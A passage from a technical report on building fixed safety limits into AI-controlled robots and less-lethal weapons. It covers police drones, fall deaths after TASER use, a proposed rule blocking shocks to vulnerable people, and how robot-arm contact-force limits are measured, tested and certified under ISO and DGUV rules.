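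According to Laser Focus World, US law requires dazzlers for police and other civilian agencies to have interlocks that prevent unsafe exposure, but exempts military equipment.

Harm also depends on factors other than distance. Binoculars concentrate the light that reaches the eye, and a rangefinder cannot detect whether the target is using them. A driver who can't see the road may crash even if their eyes are unharmed.

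A projectile launcher could use the same approach and block any shot at a person closer than its minimum range. The approach works less well for an electroshock weapon, because a rangefinder cannot measure how far a person might fall, and reducing the charge near a staircase does not make the fall proportionately gentler.

### Who flies the drone and who fires

Drones in American schools are the clearest recent examples of remotely operated less-lethal devices. In Geo.tv's *Drones to fight school shooters?* (2026), the company Campus Guardian Angel describes trial programmes in Florida and Georgia. A teacher raises the alarm by phone, and a pilot in Austin, Texas, flies a one-kilogram drone through the building using a 3D map made in advance. The pilot can talk to an armed student over a two-way radio. If the attacker is already shooting, the pilot can spray pepper gel or fly the drone into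 them.

People make all of these decisions. Bill King, the company's chief executive, said that artificial intelligence does not operate the drones and that people find this reassuring. *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (Roebuck, 2026) reports that remote pilots at Deltona High School in Florida can also use sirens and strobe lights, and that the company behind the system aims to reach an attacker within 15 seconds. *Front Line to Lunch Line* (Cortright, 2026) describes the same two methods, spraying and ramming.

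Ramming turns the drone into an impact weapon. At 10 metres per second, a one-kilogram drone carries 50 joules, about as much as the slowed projectile in the earlier example, but it has more than five times the momentum, so it is more likely to unbalance someone. Halving its speed would cut the energy to 12.5 joules. A speed cap near people would be easy to build into the flight software, but it would make the drone less effective against a gunman.

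In 2022, Axon, the maker of the TASER, announced that it was developing a remotely operated TASER drone to incapacitate a mass shooter in less than 60 seconds. A partner company's chief executive described a network of cameras "with human and AI monitoring" that could identify a threat before anyone fired. Under that plan, learned software would help detect the attacker, and a remote operator would control the weapon. Nine of the twelve members of Axon's ethics board resigned, and the company backed away from the project for the time being, according to Techdirt's *Company That Turned ‘Excited Delirium’ Into A Thing Thinks It Can Prevent School Shootings* (2022).

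Axon moved further into police drones in November 2026, when it agreed to invest $1.2 billion in the drone maker Skydio and become its exclusive distributor to public safety agencies in the United States and Canada (SecurityInfoWatch, *Axon to Invest $1.2B in Skydio, Gain Exclusive Public Safety Distribution Rights*, 2026). The companies say they want to expand a service that sends drones to emergencies as first responders. The deal alone does not mean the drones will carry weapons.

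Software can also aim a weapon while a person decides whether to fire. In 2022, the Associated Press reported that Israel had installed remotely controlled turrets in the West Bank that used AI to track targets and could fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. Human approval is only part of the protection in such a system, because the tracker could drift from a person's legs to their face after the operator approves the shot. To enforce a rule against hitting the head, the system therefore has to check the aim point at the moment of firing.

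A remote pilot also lacks some advantages of an officer at the scene. The pilot sees only what the drone's camera shows, over a link that may be slow or drop out, and a 15-second target leaves little time to look for a staircase behind the attacker. Trials of these drones can provide evidence about remote operation, but they do not test fixed limits on a learned controller, because a person makes the choices the controller would make.

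### UN guidance and the dispute over use

The main international reference is the United Nations' *Guidance on less-lethal weapons in law enforcement* (2020), which sets out general principles on the use of force and then covers each type of weapon. Under this guidance, police should generally aim impact projectiles at the lower abdomen or legs of a violent person, and only to deal with an imminent threat of injury. A projectile should also be accurate enough to land within a circle 10 centimetres across at its designated range.

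Under the aiming rule, a chest impact is usually a miss, and the viscous criterion limits the damage from such a miss. The accuracy rule could apply directly to an AI-aimed launcher, as long as testers measure the whole system, including errors in tracking a moving person. A launcher that is accurate on a test bench can still miss by 30 centimetres if its tracker lags a fifth of a second behind someone moving at 1.5 metres per second.

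UN bodies have also called for tighter rules on who may be shocked and when. Human Rights Tracker's *ICCPR concluding observations 2024, paragraph 33* summarises a recommendation that the British government follow the guidance and ban TASER use on children, disabled people and other vulnerable groups in all but the most extreme circumstances. The UN Committee against Torture, quoted in a document on Atlas of Torture, wants police to use electrical weapons only in place of lethal ones, when there is a real and immediate threat to life or a risk of serious injury.

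NIJ is more permissive, concluding that police agencies need not refrain from using electroshock weapons if they follow accepted national guidelines. It also advises officers to avoid using them on people they recognise as at risk, unless they have no other reasonable option.

Axon's argument for an armed drone starts from the same comparison with firearms that the Committee against Torture makes. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, said the only viable response to a mass shooter today is another person with a gun. Against someone who is killing people, a shock or pepper spray is the lesser harm, and a fall on the stairs may be an acceptable risk. The argument is much weaker if police later use the same drone on someone who is refusing to leave a building.

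Common Dreams (2014) reported that Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, warned that officers may rely on the label "less lethal" and fail to assess whether the force is excessive. He also asked who is responsible when police use force from a distance and something goes wrong.

Built-in limits can address only part of this dispute. A device can cap its charge, count its discharges and block firing below a set distance. But no sensor directly measures whether a threat to life is real and immediate, so a learned controller would have to infer this from images and sound. Requiring a human to authorise each discharge avoids relying on that inference, if the person can see enough of the scene and has time to refuse.

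## Rules against making a person fall

A shock or a push that stays within every limit described so far can still kill someone by making them fall and hit the ground. DGUV's rule that a robot must not knock the operator over includes no numerical limit. An electroshock weapon is meant to take away muscle control, which can itself cause a fall.

### How fast the head lands

A person who topples without bending behaves roughly like a uniform rod of mass m and length L, tipping around its feet. The centre of mass drops by half of L, which releases an energy of m × g × L / 2, where g is 9.81 metres per second squared. A rod turning about one end has a kinetic energy of m × v² / 6, where v is the speed of the other end. Setting the two equal gives

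v = √(3 × g × L)

When a person 1.7 metres tall falls, the top of the head hits the ground at 7.1 metres per second. This is about 47 times the speed at which a robot may approach a free face under the spring model, which is about 0.15 metres per second.

*Fatal traumatic brain injury with electrical weapon falls* (Kroll, Adamec and colleagues, 2016) uses a simpler estimate, the speed of a free fall from head height. For a man 1.75 metres tall, that is 5.7 metres per second, which is probably too low for a stiff fall. In the crash-test dummy experiments the paper cites, the head landed at 6.7 to 6.8 metres per second when the joints stayed locked. The rod formula also gives 6.8 for a point 10 centimetres below the top of the man's head. The head lands faster than a dropped object because the feet hardly move, so most of the energy goes into the upper body.

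Crash researchers rate such blows with the head injury criterion (HIC). They take the head's average deceleration over a stretch of the impact, in multiples of g, raise it to the power of 2.5 and multiply the result by the length of the stretch in seconds. The score is the highest value for any stretch, usually up to 15 milliseconds long. A deceleration of 100 g for 10 milliseconds scores 1,000. At a score of 700, a man of average size has about a 30% chance of a skull fracture.

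| Dummy's fall | Head speed (m/s) | HIC |
|---|---|---|
| Forward, knees locked | 6.7 | 4,100 |
| Forward, knees free | 6.5 | 3,300 |
| Backward, hips locked | 6.8 | 4,100 |
| Backward, hips free | 4.9 | 1,800 |

Even the mildest of these falls scores more than twice 700. Bending at the hips helps greatly in a backward fall because the buttocks land first.

The head hits the ground harder when a person falls while running or from a height. Kroll and colleagues calculate that it lands at about 7.5 metres per second in a fall while running at 5 metres per second, and at 9.5 in a fall from a platform 3 metres high. If the skull and the ground act like a spring, the score grows with speed to the power of 2.5, a relationship that closely fits the two backward falls in the table. The running fall would then score twice as high as their standing fall, and the platform fall 3.6 times as high.

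Softer ground lowers the score. In the same spring model, making the contact a quarter as stiff cuts the score by almost two-thirds. A lawn is therefore a safer place to fall than a pavement, unless the person lands on a stone or a kerb at its edge.

The danger also depends on which part of the head hits the ground. Some facial bones break at forces well below 3,000 newtons and absorb energy as they break, like a car's crumple zone. The back of the skull can withstand more than 10,000 newtons, so it passes more of the impact on to the brain. Kroll and colleagues therefore consider backward falls more life-threatening than forward ones.

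### What the shock takes away

Most people who fall on level ground survive because they put out their arms, bend or twist. An electroshock weapon can prevent all of these reactions. *The use of TASER devices in UK policing* (Bleetman, Hepper and Sheridan, 2022) states that a person hit by two probes more than about 23 centimetres apart stiffens and falls, without voluntary control of the movement. When the probes are closer together, the shock mainly causes pain. A stiff body probably falls more like the dummies with locked joints than like those with free joints.

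In one death that Kroll and colleagues describe, an officer shocked a handcuffed 22-year-old woman as she ran from a police station. Video shows her feet and buttocks slowing abruptly on the tarmac while her upper body kept turning. She made no visible attempt to protect herself. The back of her head struck the ground, and she went into a coma from which she never woke.

Alcohol dulls the same reactions, and several of the people in these cases were already drunk when they were shocked. That makes it harder to tell how much of the harm came from the shock, but it also means the people most likely to be shocked are less able than average to break a fall.

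### Sixteen deaths

Kroll and colleagues searched a database of 1,030 deaths worldwide that followed the use of an electroshock weapon. They found 24 people who had fallen after a shock and died of injuries to which the fall might have contributed. A retired police chief on the team maintains the database from news reports and had checked it against the manufacturer's list.

They excluded five of these as intentional jumps and three more because they judged that a brain injury from the fall was not the cause of death. Dividing the remaining 16 by an estimated 3 million field uses gives 5.3 deaths per million, plus or minus 2.6.

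The three late exclusions are debatable. In the first, a 68-year-old man died of a broken neck after a shock to the face made him fall. A rule against falls should certainly count his death, even though it was not from a brain injury. In the second, the original autopsy gave concussion as the cause of death, but a pathologist on the team overruled it in favour of "excited delirium", a contested diagnosis. In the third, a man hit his head on the pavement and never woke up, but the autopsy found no bleeding in the skull, and the medical examiner later attributed the death to the shock itself. Counting all 19 forced falls raises the rate to only 6.3 per million, so these exclusions affect the rate less than the number of uses does.

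Three of the sixteen people were at a height, on a ledge, a wall or a ladder above a roof. Four were running and one was riding a bicycle. The other eight were standing or walking at ground level. These eight averaged 53 years old, going by the ages Kroll and colleagues list, and seven of them were 49 or older. The people who were moving fast or at a height averaged 39. Kroll and colleagues report only the overall average of 46, which is about ten years above that of people who die during arrests generally. With so few cases, the difference between the groups could be partly chance, but it suggests that a fall from standing mainly endangers older people, while a fall from a height or at speed can kill younger ones.

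Many of the injuries were not obvious at first. A 62-year-old man went home from hospital after treatment for a cut to his head and died eight days later. Another seemed unhurt and died the next morning. A sensible rule therefore has to require a medical examination after the shock for anyone who may have hit their head.

### How good is the count?

Kroll sat on the corporate and scientific advisory boards of TASER International (now Axon), which partly funded the work. He and the team's pathologist had also served as expert witnesses in lawsuits over policing. The finding was unflattering to the company, because it put the risk of a fatal fall far above the team's own estimate of the risk of electrocution. But the company also supplied the figure for field uses, which it estimated from sales and typical patterns of use. If officers had fired half as often as it estimated, the risk would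 be twice as high.

The figure is also a rate per use, while a fall rule should be based on deaths per fall. Some uses involve pressing the weapon against the body, which hurts but rarely makes anyone fall, and some probes miss or land too close together to cause a fall. If only a third of the 3 million uses caused an uncontrolled fall, there were 16 deaths per million falls.

Official records do not make clear how often police fire probes. Bleetman and colleagues report that police fired them nearly 3,250 times in England and Wales in the year to March 2021, and more than 26,000 times across the UK in the four years to that date. Four years at the 2020–21 rate would give only half that total. Either use fell sharply or the two figures count different things.

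When estimated worldwide uses reached 3.9 million, there were 18 known deaths from falls, 16 from brain injuries and two from broken necks. That is 4.6 deaths per million uses, or 6.7 if the eight deaths from fires are included. The number of fatal brain injuries had not risen since the 2016 paper, although about 900,000 more uses should have added roughly five at the old rate. If that rate still applied, the chance of seeing none would be less than 1%. Officers may have become more careful, or the search for new cases may have become less thorough.

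Bozeman, Hauda and colleagues (2009) ran a better-designed check in *Safety and injury profile of conducted electrical weapons used by law enforcement*. They tracked all 1,201 uses of these weapons against suspects by six American police agencies over three years, and doctors reviewed the police and medical records. Three people had significant injuries. Two had injuries inside the skull from falls, and the third had a breakdown of muscle tissue.

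Two in 1,201 is about 1,700 per million, more than 300 times the death rate that Kroll and colleagues calculated. The estimate is rough, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 200 to 6,000 per million. The study is also far too small to test the death rate, since a fatal fall would be expected in only about one of every 150 studies of its size. But it does show that counting deaths misses most of the harm. The worldwide tally for 3.9 million uses includes only one person with permanent brain damage from a fall. At the six agencies' rate, about 6,500 people would have had this kind of head injury, and it is hard to believe that only one of the survivors had lasting damage.

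Independent reviews add little about falls. *Human Health Risks of Conducted Electrical Weapon Exposure* (Baliatsas, Gerbecks and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies and found no evidence of lasting harm, but most participants were fit police officers or trainees, and the manufacturer at least partly funded 17 of the studies. It excluded case reports, where many fall injuries first appear. *Injury rates following conducted electrical weapons and other less-lethal force modalities* (Nielsen, Munkholm and colleagues, 2025) looked at real police work. The injury rates in its sources ranged from 0 to 75.6%, partly because researchers disagree about whether a probe puncture is an injury. It could not calculate a separate rate for serious injuries.

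### What the rules for officers say

The manufacturer already warns against shocking people in many of these situations. According to the *Montpelier VT Taser Report and Recommendations* (2011), a critical review for a city in Vermont, the company listed people who could fall and hit their heads and people who were on an elevated area, in motion, in water or restrained. Water is dangerous because someone who cannot control their muscles can't keep their face above the surface.

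Kroll and colleagues accept that following the warnings about height, running and cycling could have prevented eight of the 16 deaths. They call this "utopian reasoning" because it does not tell an officer what to do instead. Their objection is strong when the person is attacking someone, but weaker for the six of the 16 who were unarmed and running away.

Vermont has turned such warnings into law. Vermont Statutes Online's *Statewide policy; electronic control devices; reporting* requires officers to follow all of the manufacturer's recommendations for reducing injuries and to take account of people who are more easily hurt. Fleeing alone does not justify a shock. The statute does not mention height or falls, so those conditions come only from the manufacturer's warnings and could change whenever the manufacturer rewrites them. A warning about anyone who "could fall and hit their heads"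 is also useless as a condition for a machine, because it describes nearly everyone who is standing.

The height and speed conditions do not cover falls like the one that killed Clare Nowland. In May 2023, police found Nowland, a 95-year-old with symptoms of dementia, in a room at her care home in Cooma, Australia. She was using her walking frame and holding a steak knife (RNZ, 2025). An officer fired his TASER at her, and she fell backwards, hit her head and died a week later from bleeding in the brain. Police said the fatal injuries came from the blow to her head, not from the shock (ABC News, *An Australia police officer who shocked a 95-year-old woman with a Taser*).

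She was indoors on a level floor and barely moving, so only a rule about frailty could have protected her. A jury convicted the officer, Kristian White, of manslaughter. According to NSW Courts' *NSW Police Officer Who Fatally Tasered Great-Grandmother Avoids Prison*, the judge said at sentencing in March 2025 that the jury would have inferred that a reasonable person in White's position would not have used a TASER. White received a two-year good behaviour bond. Bolza and Lang's *Kristian White* reports that an appeal court refused to jail him.

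An inquest in May 2026 heard that police and paramedics had several alternatives, such as calling Nowland's daughter to help calm her, according to The Nightly's *Clare Nowland inquest examines police training after fatal Cooma nursing home tasering*. AAP's *Options aplenty for Taser cop, gran's inquest told* adds that officers in the state had no dementia-specific training when she died. Nowland's walking frame is the useful detail for a machine, because a camera can recognise a frame much more reliably than it can estimate age or bone strength, and people who need one fall easily.

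### Robots that push, pull or take support away

A robot does not need to paralyse anyone to make them fall. A standing person can keep their balance without taking a step as long as

x + v / √(g / h)

stays above the area covered by the feet. Here x is the horizontal position of the person's centre of mass, v is its speed and h is its height. For h of 0.94 metres, the square root is about 3.2 per second. If the centre of mass is 10 centimetres from the edge of the feet, a sudden shove that sets it moving at more than 0.32 metres per second forces a step. For someone who weighs 75 kg, that takes an impulse of 24 newton-seconds.

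A quick knock from a light arm usually delivers an impulse well below this. An arm with an effective mass of 5.5 kg that hits at 1.5 metres per second and stops on contact delivers about 8 newton-seconds. But an arm that keeps pushing at 220 newtons, the limit Behrens and Pliske recommend for an impact on the thigh, reaches 24 newton-seconds in about a tenth of a second. After half a second, the longest contact that still counts as brief, the impulse would be more than four times what it takes to force a step.

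A slow push can be gentler still. The steady force that tips a person who neither steps nor leans into it is

F = m × g × b / H

where b is the distance from the centre of mass to the edge of the feet and H is the height of the push. At the breastbone, 1.3 metres up, F is 57 newtons for the same person, while the pain-based limit for slow pressing there is 90. For someone who weighs 50 kg and has a margin of only 5 centimetres, F is 19 newtons, about the weight of two litres of water.

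These calculated thresholds mark when a person has to take a step to stay upright. A healthy adult can take that step, but an older person may step too late or not far enough, and nobody can step back safely at the top of a stair. The model doesn't estimate how often a step fails. Before adopting a number, a developer would need to test pushes on people similar to the intended users, in safety harnesses, as the pain researchers tested pressure on volunteers.

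A mobile robot that rolls into someone's shins unbalances them differently, by carrying their feet along while their upper body stays behind. If the robot is heavy and keeps rolling, its speed replaces v. It forces a step at 0.32 metres per second, or at 0.16 for someone with a 5-centimetre margin. The draft of ISO 10218-2 treats 0.25 metres per second as safe for robot arms, which is between these two speeds. Stopping against the person's feet is not completely safe either, because the robot may then block the step they need to take.

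During a handover, a robot can tip a person over by pulling back an object they are gripping. At a height of 1.1 metres, a pull of 67 newtons is enough, which is less than half the 140-newton limit for slow pressing on a hand. A fixed rule could make the gripper open when the pull reaches 30 newtons.

The same fallback would be dangerous in a robot that holds people up. A machine lifting a patient out of bed has to keep hold and lower them slowly when something goes wrong. A powered walking frame must not roll away, but it must not stop abruptly either, because its user's body keeps moving. For a user with a 5-centimetre margin, the model's deceleration limit is only about 0.5 metres per second squared, ignoring any support from the handles. At that deceleration, a frame moving at 0.8 metres per second needs about 60 centimetres to stop, so it has to detect a stair from farther away than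 that.

An exoskeleton can cause a fall through timing alone. In this model, a small lean nearly triples every 0.3 seconds. If the motors hold back a swinging leg for that long, the wearer may feel no pain but still not have a foot in the right place to stop the fall. A limit on joint torque does not rule this out. The exoskeleton also needs a control rule against resisting a step the wearer has begun, and joints that give way slowly if the power fails.

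### A fall rule written out

The table below shows possible conditions for an electroshock weapon under a learned controller. The last column applies each condition to the 16 deaths, using the ages and postures that Kroll and colleagues list.

| Input | Blocks the discharge if | If unknown | Deaths covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | The ground rises or drops by more than 0.3 m within 2.5 m of the person | Block | 3 |
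| Water | The person is in water or within 2.5 m of it | Block | 0 |
| Speed | The person is moving faster than 2 m/s or riding anything | Block | 5 |
| Frailty | The person looks under 18, 50 or older, or pregnant, or uses a walking aid | Block | 8 |

The filter then applies four steps:

1. If any condition is met or unknown, do not fire. Keep a distance, give a spoken warning and alert a human operator.
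2. If every condition is clear, ask the operator to authorise a single discharge of five seconds.
3. Let the operator override a block only if the law would otherwise allow them to use a firearm.
4. After any discharge, call for a medical examination.

The radius of 2.5 metres allows for a body's length and a short stumble. An ordinary kerb is below the height threshold, but a flight of stairs exceeds it, whether it leads up or down. The rule assumes that the ground is hard rather than taking the type of ground as an input, because at least 14 of the 16 people fell on a hard surface or struck one.

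Two people meet more than one condition, so the rule would have blocked 14 of the 16 discharges. It would also have blocked the shock to Clare Nowland, who met two of the conditions. This test favors the rule, because the age limit was chosen after seeing the list of deaths, and a camera would have had to estimate ages that the researchers took from records. Of the two people the rule would not have protected, one was 49 and the other was a 32-year-old man who fell on a pavement after a traffic stop. The only condition on the surroundings that would have saved him is a ban on using the weapon on hard ground, which would rule out most streets.

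The height condition also has a gap. Kroll and colleagues excluded the case of a man who had stood on the edge of a bridge for about 20 hours. An officer shocked him when he stepped away from the edge, but the shock failed to disable him and he jumped over the railing. If he was more than 2.5 metres from the edge when the officer fired, the rule would have allowed the shot. A wider radius would help on a bridge, but it would also block the weapon in many buildings.

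Blocking a shot can also lead to injuries. The 14 people whom the rule would have protected included a 57-year-old man swinging a crowbar and a 62-year-old man who had told police that he had fired a gun. If the weapon does not fire, officers may use batons, dogs or firearms instead. Nielsen and colleagues found weak evidence that electroshock weapons injure fewer people than batons and dogs do. The override is meant for these cases, but it also returns the decision to someone under pressure. At night or in a crowd, several inputs will be unknown, so the filter would block nearly every shot. If the operator overrides it every time, the rule will not prevent any falls.

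## How a limit is chosen, tested and approved

To choose a limit for the robot arm at the workbench, an engineer first lists the ways it could hurt someone. DGUV tells engineers to consider people who reach into the work area by reflex, lean over to watch, clear a fault or grab a falling part, as well as cases where an arm or tool bumps into someone. The list would include the gripper coming down on a hand lying flat on the table.

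### Rating the risk

ISO 13849-1, the standard that defines the performance levels, includes a chart for deciding how reliable the protection against each hazard must be. The engineer rates how severe the injury would be, how often people face the hazard, and whether they could avoid it.

| Injury | Exposure | Avoidable | Hardly avoidable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight, heals fully | Rare or brief | a | b |
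| Slight, heals fully | Frequent or long | b | c |
| Serious or fatal | Rare or brief | c | d |
| Serious or fatal | Frequent or long | d | e |

A crushed hand is a serious injury, and a worker who loads parts by hand faces the hazard all day, so the chart gives level d if the worker could usually pull away in time and level e if not. DGUV asks for level d, with a design in which no single fault disables the protection. For a rule that blocks shocks to people on stairs, the chart gives level d if such encounters are rare and level e if they are common, because a person paralysed by the shock cannot avoid the fall.

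The engineer has to rate the arm as it would behave without the protection. With a learned controller, that means assuming the fastest motion the motors can produce, even if the controller usually moves the arm gently. The rating still depends on judgement, and two competent engineers may disagree about whether a hand could escape. The levels that result from their different answers differ tenfold in the failure rate they allow.

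### From a published limit to a target force

The company next has to decide whom to protect. The specification's limit for a trapped hand is 140 newtons, but the most sensitive tenth of the Mainz volunteers felt pain at 35 newtons or less on the finger pad. To keep nine in ten healthy adults from feeling pain there, the company has to cut the force to 35 newtons and the research arm's speed from 0.22 to about 0.05 metres per second. No experiment can settle whether preventing some people's pain is worth the robot's lost output, so the company should record who made that choice and why.

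The engineer then adds a margin for measurement error. DGUV's *Correct evaluation of collaborative robot safety* (2021) reports that instruments from different makers typically differed by 5 to 10% of the maximum force under the same load. Allowing for 10% lowers the target from 140 to 127 newtons.

Force readings also vary between repeated impacts. Suppose the readings at one speed have a standard deviation (their typical distance from the average) of 10 newtons, and the engineer wants no more than one in a thousand to exceed 127 newtons. If the readings follow a bell curve, their average can be at most 96 newtons, so the engineer has to lower the speed to about 0.15 metres per second.

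An average below the limit is therefore not enough. *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) reports 60 impacts on a measuring device at 0.4 metres per second, with an average force of 98 newtons and a spread of 44. The paper concludes that its force estimates are conservative and safe under the ISO standard, using the 140-newton limit. If the spread is a standard deviation and the readings follow a bell curve, about one impact in six exceeded that limit. The paper says the forces would have been about 20% higher without the extra foam on the device, which on the same assumptions would put about a third of them over the limit. It attributes the spread partly to off-centre hits, which are a fault of the test, and partly to variation in exactly when the robot carried out its stop command, which would also occur with a real hand.

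### The measuring device and the worst place to hit

To measure contact, a tester uses a device that imitates a body part. A spring represents the deeper tissue, and a rubber pad represents the skin. A force sensor records the load, and a pressure film records how it spreads.

*Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) describes a commercial version that measures forces from 20 to 500 newtons with a certified error of up to 3 newtons. Once the force reaches 20 newtons, the device takes 1,000 readings a second for five seconds. It would have recorded nothing in Mulkana and colleagues' handovers, where the forces stayed below 10 newtons. DGUV also asks for at least 1,000 readings a second, four times as many as Mulkana and colleagues took. It then has testers smooth the signal by filtering out frequencies above about 100 hertz.

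DGUV lists a spring for each body region, with stiffness ranging from 10 newtons per millimetre for the abdomen to 150 for the forehead. It says that changing springs made little difference in practice, so a tester can use the 75-newton-per-millimetre spring throughout if the robot cannot reach the head or neck. In the spring model, a clamped impact would produce 2.7 times as much force with that spring as with the abdomen's. If the model is right, the shortcut errs on the side of safety by making the test stricter than necessary for soft body parts.

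A free hand is harder to imitate, because a fixed device cannot recoil and would read about 900 newtons at the permitted free-hand speed. ISO (2023) offers two remedies in ISO/PAS 5672, its specification for measuring contact forces. The tester can use a device with a measuring unit that moves, or keep the device fixed and convert the reading. In the spring model, the conversion factor is

√(m_H / (m_R + m_H))

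which is 0.31 for a hand and the research arm. The 900 newtons then count as 280, exactly the limit for a brief contact. A moving device needs about the right mass. The one in the soft-skin study weighed 5.3 kg, almost nine times the specification's value for a hand, and with the research arm it would read about 2.2 times the force on a real hand.

According to ISO, ISO/PAS 5672 does not explain how to find the contacts worth measuring, and it does not cover falls. The engineer therefore has to choose the worst combinations of speed, posture, edge and body part. A force map, which predicts contact force from the robot's position and speed, can help. *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) describes tests in which two commercial arms struck a measuring device at different positions and speeds, and researchers fitted a prediction function to the results.

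DGUV says a well-planned path can reduce the measurements to a few selected contacts. A learned controller may have no fixed path, so the engineer can confine it to a known space with monitored position limits. The engineer then has to look for the worst contact anywhere in that space, including contacts with the elbow and forearm.

DGUV also requires testers to switch off any force or speed limit that isn't a designated safety function, or to assume the worst case. This rule matters even more for learned controllers. Testers couldn't, for example, rely on the ContactRL policy's learned gentle contact. A tester who accepted its energy clamp as a safety function would run the arm into the fixed device at the maximum speed the clamp allows. The spring model predicts a force of at least 212 newtons in that test. A tester who rejected the clamp because it runs in ordinary software would have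 to use the arm's top speed.

### What 360 clean trials can prove

Trials with people answer a different question, which is how often the whole system breaks its limit in ordinary use. If every trial has the same chance p of a violation and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

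None of the 360 ContactRL handovers came near the 50-newton threshold, so the upper bound on the rate of exceeding it is 0.83%. At that rate, a robot that takes 500 objects a day from people's hands would exceed the threshold about four times a day.

The trials were also not independent. Twelve people each did 30 handovers, with five objects, two poses and three repetitions. Mulkana and colleagues report that some participants consistently allowed higher forces while others were more cautious, so a person's second trial partly repeats the first. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by

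1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of trials per person and ρ is how strongly one person's results resemble each other, from 0 to 1. With a ρ of only 0.1, the 360 trials count as about 92, and the bound rises to 3.2%. If each person's results were identical, only 12 trials would count and the bound would be 22%. For the same number of handovers, 360 people doing one each would be much better evidence than 12 people doing 30.

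In 95% of the handovers the force stayed under 7 newtons, far below the limit of 50, so small variations in an ordinary handover are unlikely to cause a violation. The count alone could not show this. A violation would more likely come from a situation absent from the trials, such as a hand pinned against a table, and more trials with open palms would not show how often that happens.

### Why trials cannot settle rare harms

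Known deaths from falls and fires after electroshock weapon use come to about 6.7 per million uses. A trial would need about 450,000 uses without a death to show with 95% confidence that a new device's rate is no higher. That would take 15,000 volunteers at 30 uses each, and no ethics board would approve shocking people on pavements to measure a death rate.

Even a device whose true death rate was half as high would probably fail such a test, because it would have a 78% chance of at least one death in 450,000 uses. After one death, the trial would have to reach about 710,000 uses to support the same claim.

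Hardware failures are just as rare. To show by trial that a safety function meets performance level d, a company would have to run it for three million hours without a dangerous failure, or about 340 years on one machine. Engineers instead calculate the failure rate from tests of components. Ding and colleagues explain that for a power switch, engineers start from its B10 life, the number of operations by which a tenth of switches have failed. A laboratory that operates a switch once a second reaches a million operations in 12 days, equivalent to more than 11 years of use at ten operations an hour.

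If 10% of the switches have failed dangerously by a million operations (their B10 value), the standard's method puts the average life at ten million operations, or a million hours at ten operations an hour. Two switches in series are better, but a shared cause such as heat may disable both, so the reference calculation that Ding and colleagues cite assumes that 10% of failures have a shared cause. It also assumes that the controller detects at least 99% of dangerous faults. These calculations don't work for a learned balance policy, because nobody has an equivalent of B10 for a network in a situation its training did not cover.

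The remaining evidence comes from mechanics. If a separate safety controller keeps the arm below a certain speed and motor force, a few measurements at the worst contact points show the maximum force on a hand, whatever the policy does. The reliability of that maximum depends on finding those points and on how often the safety controller fails, both of which are much easier to study than every possible behaviour of the policy.

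Field data can reveal hazards that everyone missed, but only slowly and after someone gets hurt. At 6.7 deaths per million uses, we would expect about three deaths in 450,000 uses. If a design change doubled the rate, we would expect about six, but six or more would occur by chance about one time in twelve without any change. More frequent events give better early warning. For the weapon, these include serious head injuries from falls, which are far more common than deaths. For the arm, a company can log every time the filter intervenes and every contact above 20 newtons.

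DGUV says the German ordinance on industrial safety requires regular inspections, which should take place yearly. DGUV also calls for new measurements or checks after a crash, a repair, or a change of parts or program, and warns that worn joints and brakes can alter the forces.

### What retraining does to the evidence

A retrained policy is a different controller, so 360 clean trials of the old version put no bound on the new one. The policy may behave almost identically after a small update, but the developer has to test it to find out. A developer that retrains every month will never collect 450,000 uses of a single version. The table shows how much of the earlier evidence remains useful if the filter and its limits stay the same.

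| Evidence | After the policy changes |
|---|---|
| Pain and injury limits | Still valid |
| Forces measured at the highest speed the safety controller allows | Still valid for the same tools, postures and contact points |
| Failure rate of the safety controller | Still valid |
| List of worst contact points | Check against the new motions |
| Trials with the policy in control | Repeat |
| Tests of a separate vision model that selects the limit | Still valid only if it works as well on what the cameras see during the new motions |

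Under DGUV's rule against counting the policy's own restraint, measurements are taken without that restraint, so they remain valid when it changes. DGUV's advice to measure again after a program change is still sensible, because a new policy may bring the arm's elbow close to someone for the first time. But if the safety controller already confines every link of the arm, a short check could replace the full set of measurements.

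### What ISO 10218 covers

The Association for Advancing Automation, the American robotics trade body, announced the revised ISO 10218 in February 2025, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). The second part of the standard absorbs most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066. ISO (2025) avoids the term "collaborative robot" because a company can validate only an application as collaborative, not a robot by itself. The application includes the arm, the gripper, the workpieces and the task program. A certificate for the arm alone therefore doesn't establish that the robot can safely hand someone a screwdriver. If a learned policy replaces the task program, changing the policy also changes the validated application.

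ISO labels the annex with the contact limits "informative", meaning it is guidance, and the annex on the reliability of safety functions "normative", meaning it is binding on anyone who claims to follow the standard. A company could use different force limits, but in practice it would need a good reason and its own evidence.

The standard assumes that the people near the robot are working adults and that the public is kept out. ISO excludes law enforcement, military use, healthcare, prosthetics, consumer products, service robots that the public can reach, and machines that lift or carry people. For an arm mounted on a mobile platform, it also excludes the hazards of the platform's movement. Of this report's two main examples, the standard covers the workbench arm but not the electroshock weapon.

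ISO 13482 fills part of that gap. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots, including mobile servants, exoskeletons that assist movement and robots that carry people. It excludes medical devices, military robots and robots that use public force, so the weapon falls outside both standards. ISO's committee later drafted a revision for service robots more generally. ISO allows ISO/PAS 5672 to be used for professional service robots as well as industrial ones, so hotel and hospital suppliers at least have a common way to measure contact.

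The main international document on AI in safety functions is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024. It distinguishes three groups: AI that carries out a safety function, AI that could interfere with one, and AI that engineers have kept separate from it. A vision model that selects the speed limit belongs in the first group. A learned policy behind an independent speed limiter belongs in the third if the separation holds. The report describes methods but sets no requirements. A successor project, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to supply them.

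### The European rules

The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. The original date was 14 January, but a correction changed it, according to the compliance consultancy IBF Solutions. The regulation excludes weapons, so it matters for the arm but not for the electroshock device.

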